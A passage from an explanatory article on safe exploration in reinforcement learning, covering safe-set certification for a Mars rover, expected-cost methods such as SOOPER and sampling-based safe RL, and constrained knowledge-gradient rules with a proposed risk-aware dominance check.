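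To certify cells it has not visited, the rover assumes that safety changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l is the lower confidence bound at a certified cell, then a cell at distance d passes when

l − L × d ≥ h.

Suppose h is 0, L is 0.1 and the estimate at the rover's cell is 0.45, plus or minus 0.15. The lower bound is 0.30, so cells up to three steps away pass. If more measurements narrow the margin to 0.05, the lower bound rises to 0.40 and cells four steps away pass too. The rover must also be able to enter a new cell from the certified set and return through certified cells, which rules out a crater with a safe floor but no way out.

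The upper confidence bounds show which other cells might still be safe. An expander is a certified cell from which the rover can reach one of these in a single move. The rover travels through certified cells to the expander with the widest interval, takes a measurement there and updates the set. Once every interval in the set is narrow enough, the rover stops expanding the set and pursues reward inside it.

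If the assumptions hold, the rover has at least a 95% chance, or whatever level the designer chooses, of never entering an unsafe cell, even while learning. The reward guarantee is looser. At the settings used in the experiments, it allows the average reward per step to fall more than 0.16 below that of the best safe policy.

Murali and colleagues tested CoLSAFE-MDP on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, counting slopes above 29° as unsafe. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time without a violation. An older method based on Gaussian processes, a flexible but slower statistical model, took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe cell. The paper reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many cells, but this comparison is unreliable because its count of 1,979 exceeds the grid's 1,600 cells.

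### What the guarantee needs

Without a safe starting point, the agent's first action may be unsafe. The smoothness assumption, here the limit L, matters just as much. If safety in the example actually fell by 0.2 per cell, the cell three steps away could have a value of 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15, and the rover would have certified an unsafe cell. Setting L at 0.2 would avoid this, but the rover could then certify only the next cell.

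Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove this in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* for agents that are unsure where their actions lead. The agent can collect data only inside its safe zone, so it can enlarge the zone only if those data provide information about actions outside it.

They describe safe exploration as a loop. A larger safe zone provides more data, which make the agent's model more accurate, and a more accurate model lets the agent certify a larger zone. The loop ends at an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve, and the agent may never be able to take some safe actions. The table shows how much of the largest possible safe zone their algorithm covered when it stopped.

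| Task | Rounds | Share of the safe zone covered |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a point steered by its acceleration) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The algorithm never violated a constraint, but its starting models were built to include the true outcome of every action. The tests therefore show how far a zone can grow when the assumptions are right.

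A small increase in the assumed smoothness limit can also stop growth abruptly. For the double integrator, the true limit is 1.73. With an assumed limit of 1.90, the algorithm still covered the whole zone, but with 2.00 it covered about 1%. When the researchers removed the small region in which the agent knew the exact results of its actions, the algorithm covered 0.04%. They recommend starting with too high a limit and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value, which is hard to do when the true value is unknown.

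The confidence intervals must also be right, since an interval that is too narrow can lead the method to certify an unsafe action. The certificate covers only the harm that the safety function measures, so a limit on slopes doesn't protect a rover from soft sand. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the assumed boundary was wrong because the environments were connected to the internet.

### Two methods for larger problems

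Checking every state is impractical for a robot with many continuous measurements. Two related research teams at ETH Zurich instead limit the expected total harm, such as collisions, over a whole episode.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy to fall back on, which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent can take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 but not one with a pessimistic future cost of 7.

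The agent can therefore enter situations that the cautious policy would avoid, as long as that policy could still get it out at low cost. The safety proof relies on the strong assumption that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy.

SOOPER stayed within its limits on all five simulated tasks in which the agent had trained under slightly wrong physics. The researchers also trained it directly on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres. Over five training runs, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit.

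Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, randomly draw several possible models of the environment and allow only policies that stay within the safety budget in all of them. This works if at least one model is close to the real environment. If each draw has a 1% chance of being close enough in one dimension of the state, 299 draws give a 95% chance that at least one is. With four independent dimensions, the chance per draw falls to one in 100 million, and the agent would need about 300 million draws for the same 95% chance. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the number of samples can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice.

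Their agent also treats exploration as a requirement instead of a bonus. It maximises reward among the permitted policies that pass through enough uncertain territory. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the agent doesn't have to explore further. Exploration ends once no permitted policy does. In two simulated tasks, the method stayed within its limits throughout, while a version that checked only the average model broke them in both. In three training runs on a race car, the method improved on its starting policy without exceeding the cost limit.

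The safety proofs apply to well-calibrated statistical models, but the race cars used ensembles of neural networks, so the evidence for their safety comes from the experiments. A limit on expected cost is also weaker than a ban on unsafe states. Under such a limit, a 1% chance of a collision with a cost of 100 counts the same as a scrape that is certain to happen and has a cost of 1.

### Using the knowledge gradient inside a safe set

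A value-of-information rule can choose among actions once another part of the system has determined which are permitted. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way for robots that may skid or slip. An ordinary exploration algorithm, which may ignore safety, proposes places to visit. A safety layer then plans how to reach them without leaving the states it classifies as safe, allowing for random movements. With KG, the simplest version would pick the arm with the highest μ + Hν among those certified safe.

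Confining exploration to actions shown to be safe does not prevent dominated actions. If both arms in the central example are certified and H is 9, KG still picks arm 2. The safety check can even cause the error. KG correctly picks arm 1 when the learner can also use a third arm known to succeed 30% of the time, but switches to arm 2 if the safety check removes that third arm.

Banning dominated arms, as non-dominated KG does, doesn't make the remaining arms safe. The safety check has to come first, and the dominance check should compare only the arms that pass it. Otherwise, if arm 1 dominates arm 2 but only arm 2 is certified safe, the dominance check removes arm 2 and the safety check then removes arm 1, leaving the learner with no arms.

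Even then, the dominance check can keep the safe set from growing. Suppose a learner has two certified arms. Arm A has a mean of 0.5 and some uncertainty. Arm B is known to succeed 30% of the time, so A dominates it. But one pull of B has a 50% chance of showing that a third arm, C, is safe, and C has a mean of 0.8. Pulling B instead of A lowers the expected reward by 0.2 on that pull, but raises the expected reward of each later pull by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. Two later pulls would more than make up for the loss, but a ban on dominated actions would rule out B.

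Ordinary KG would not pull B either, because pulling B changes no arm's mean. A designer could fix this by calculating the KG value over the set as it will be after the observation, which gives B a value of 0.15. But if certifying C took two pulls of B, the first pull would again have a value of zero, because KG counts only the benefit of the next observation. KG neglects uncertain arms for the same reason.

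*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem by rewarding information about safety directly. Its method measures how much a test inside the safe set would reveal about whether a setting outside it is safe, and combines this measure with a rule for gaining information about the best achievable value. A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no published method that uses KG itself inside a certified-safe set.

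It is also unclear whether an index rule can stay optimal under a safety limit. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020) studies a bandit problem in which the expected reward must stay above a threshold in every round. The paper conjectures that a policy resembling the Gittins index is optimal in a more general version of its model.

### Versions of KG with constraints

KG has no separate term for risk. It assumes risk-neutrality, so it values an uncertain outcome by its average (Frazier, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, 2018). Several researchers have added constraints to the offline version, but mainly to protect the final recommendation.

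Ungredda and Branke (2021), in *Bayesian Optimisation for Constrained Problems*, score each design by its expected performance multiplied by the probability that it meets the constraints. Their constrained KG picks the test expected to raise the best score the most, compared with keeping the current recommendation.

Suppose design A has an expected performance of 10 and a 50% chance of meeting the constraints, for a score of 5. Design B has an expected performance of 6 and a 90% chance, for a score of 5.4, so B is the current recommendation. If one test settles whether a design meets the constraints, testing A raises the expected best score to

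(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 5.4) = 7.7,

a gain of 2.3. Testing B would gain only 0.5. Constrained KG therefore tests A, which has a 50% chance of violating the constraints. A safe-set method that required 95% confidence would allow neither test.

That is fine in a simulator, where a violation during testing does no damage. On a live system, it could send the learner towards the actions whose safety is most in doubt. Ungredda and Branke also prove that if the number of designs is finite, their rule tests every design infinitely often, including the unsafe ones.

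An earlier method, from *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021), multiplies the knowledge-gradient (KG) value of a test by the probability that the tested design meets the constraints. This discourages risky tests without ruling them out. The method still chooses a test with a 50% chance of a violation over a safe one if the risky test's KG value is more than twice as high.

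In some problems, the learner can check performance and constraints separately. Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimisation*, extend constrained KG to this case and find that it can get stuck in regions it has already explored. Suppose the best known design is worth 6, and a new design is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability and has a 50% chance of meeting the constraints. Checking only its performance can raise its expected value to at most 10 × 0.5 = 5. Checking only the constraints can also raise it to at most 5, the design's expected performance. Both values are below 6, so neither check is worth anything by itself. Checking both has a 25% chance of revealing a design worth 10 that meets the constraints, for an expected gain of 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1.

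Wang Lin and colleagues therefore also calculate the value of doing all the checks at once and choose that option when it offers the most value for the resources it uses. An agent that can check an action's safety in a simulator before trying it for real could face the same problem.

### Adding risk to the dominance check

A designer could extend the dominance check by adding an estimate r of each arm's chance of doing harm. The agent would then exclude arm 2 only if some arm 1 has

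μ₁ > μ₂, n₁ < n₂ and r₁ ≤ r₂.

The first two comparisons are the original check, and the third requires that arm 1 appear no more dangerous than arm 2. As before, the greedy arm is always available. This extended check is a suggestion, and the calculations below only illustrate how it would behave.

The earlier example of two tools shows why the third comparison is useful. The original check could exclude the familiar tool, even though its estimated hazard was only 0.2%, compared with 2% for the new one. The extended check would keep the familiar tool.

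But the extra comparison can also reintroduce the original error. Suppose the designer's initial belief about each arm in the central example is again equivalent to one accident in 50 uses. Arm 1 has been pulled once and arm 2 twice, all without accidents, so their estimated hazards are 1/51 (1.96%) and 1/52 (1.92%). Arm 1 looks slightly riskier because it has had one fewer safe pull, so the agent no longer excludes arm 2, and KG picks it.

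A 0.1-percentage-point allowance for differences in risk would fix this example and still keep the familiar tool. With many arms, such allowances could add up, since each excluded arm might have been slightly safer than the one that excluded it. Applying a fixed limit on risk first would cap this increase. The designer would also have to exempt actions that could enlarge the safe set, such as arm B above.

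The check is much harder to apply to an agent that writes its own commands. Such an agent can produce more commands than anyone could list, and it will have tried hardly any of them. Untried commands may all start with the same expected reward, evidence count and risk, so the check can't separate them. Smoothness is also doubtful here, because one extra space can turn a command that deletes a single folder into one that deletes far more.

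The extended check also has the same difficulty with correlated beliefs as the original. Ungredda and Branke observe that constrained KG often tests designs close to the best one instead of the best one itself, and a dominance check might exclude those nearby designs.

Neural networks have no evidence count. SOOPER trains several networks and uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty, which Wendl and colleagues found reliable in practice. An agent could compare spreads instead of evidence counts, but the spread of a small ensemble is only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Suppose five networks make independent, normally distributed predictions, and the true variance is inversely proportional to the amount of evidence. If one action has twice as much evidence as another, the ensemble will rank their uncertainty in the wrong order about 26% of the time. With four times as much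 evidence, this falls to about 10%. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so their predictions can agree even where the agent has little evidence.
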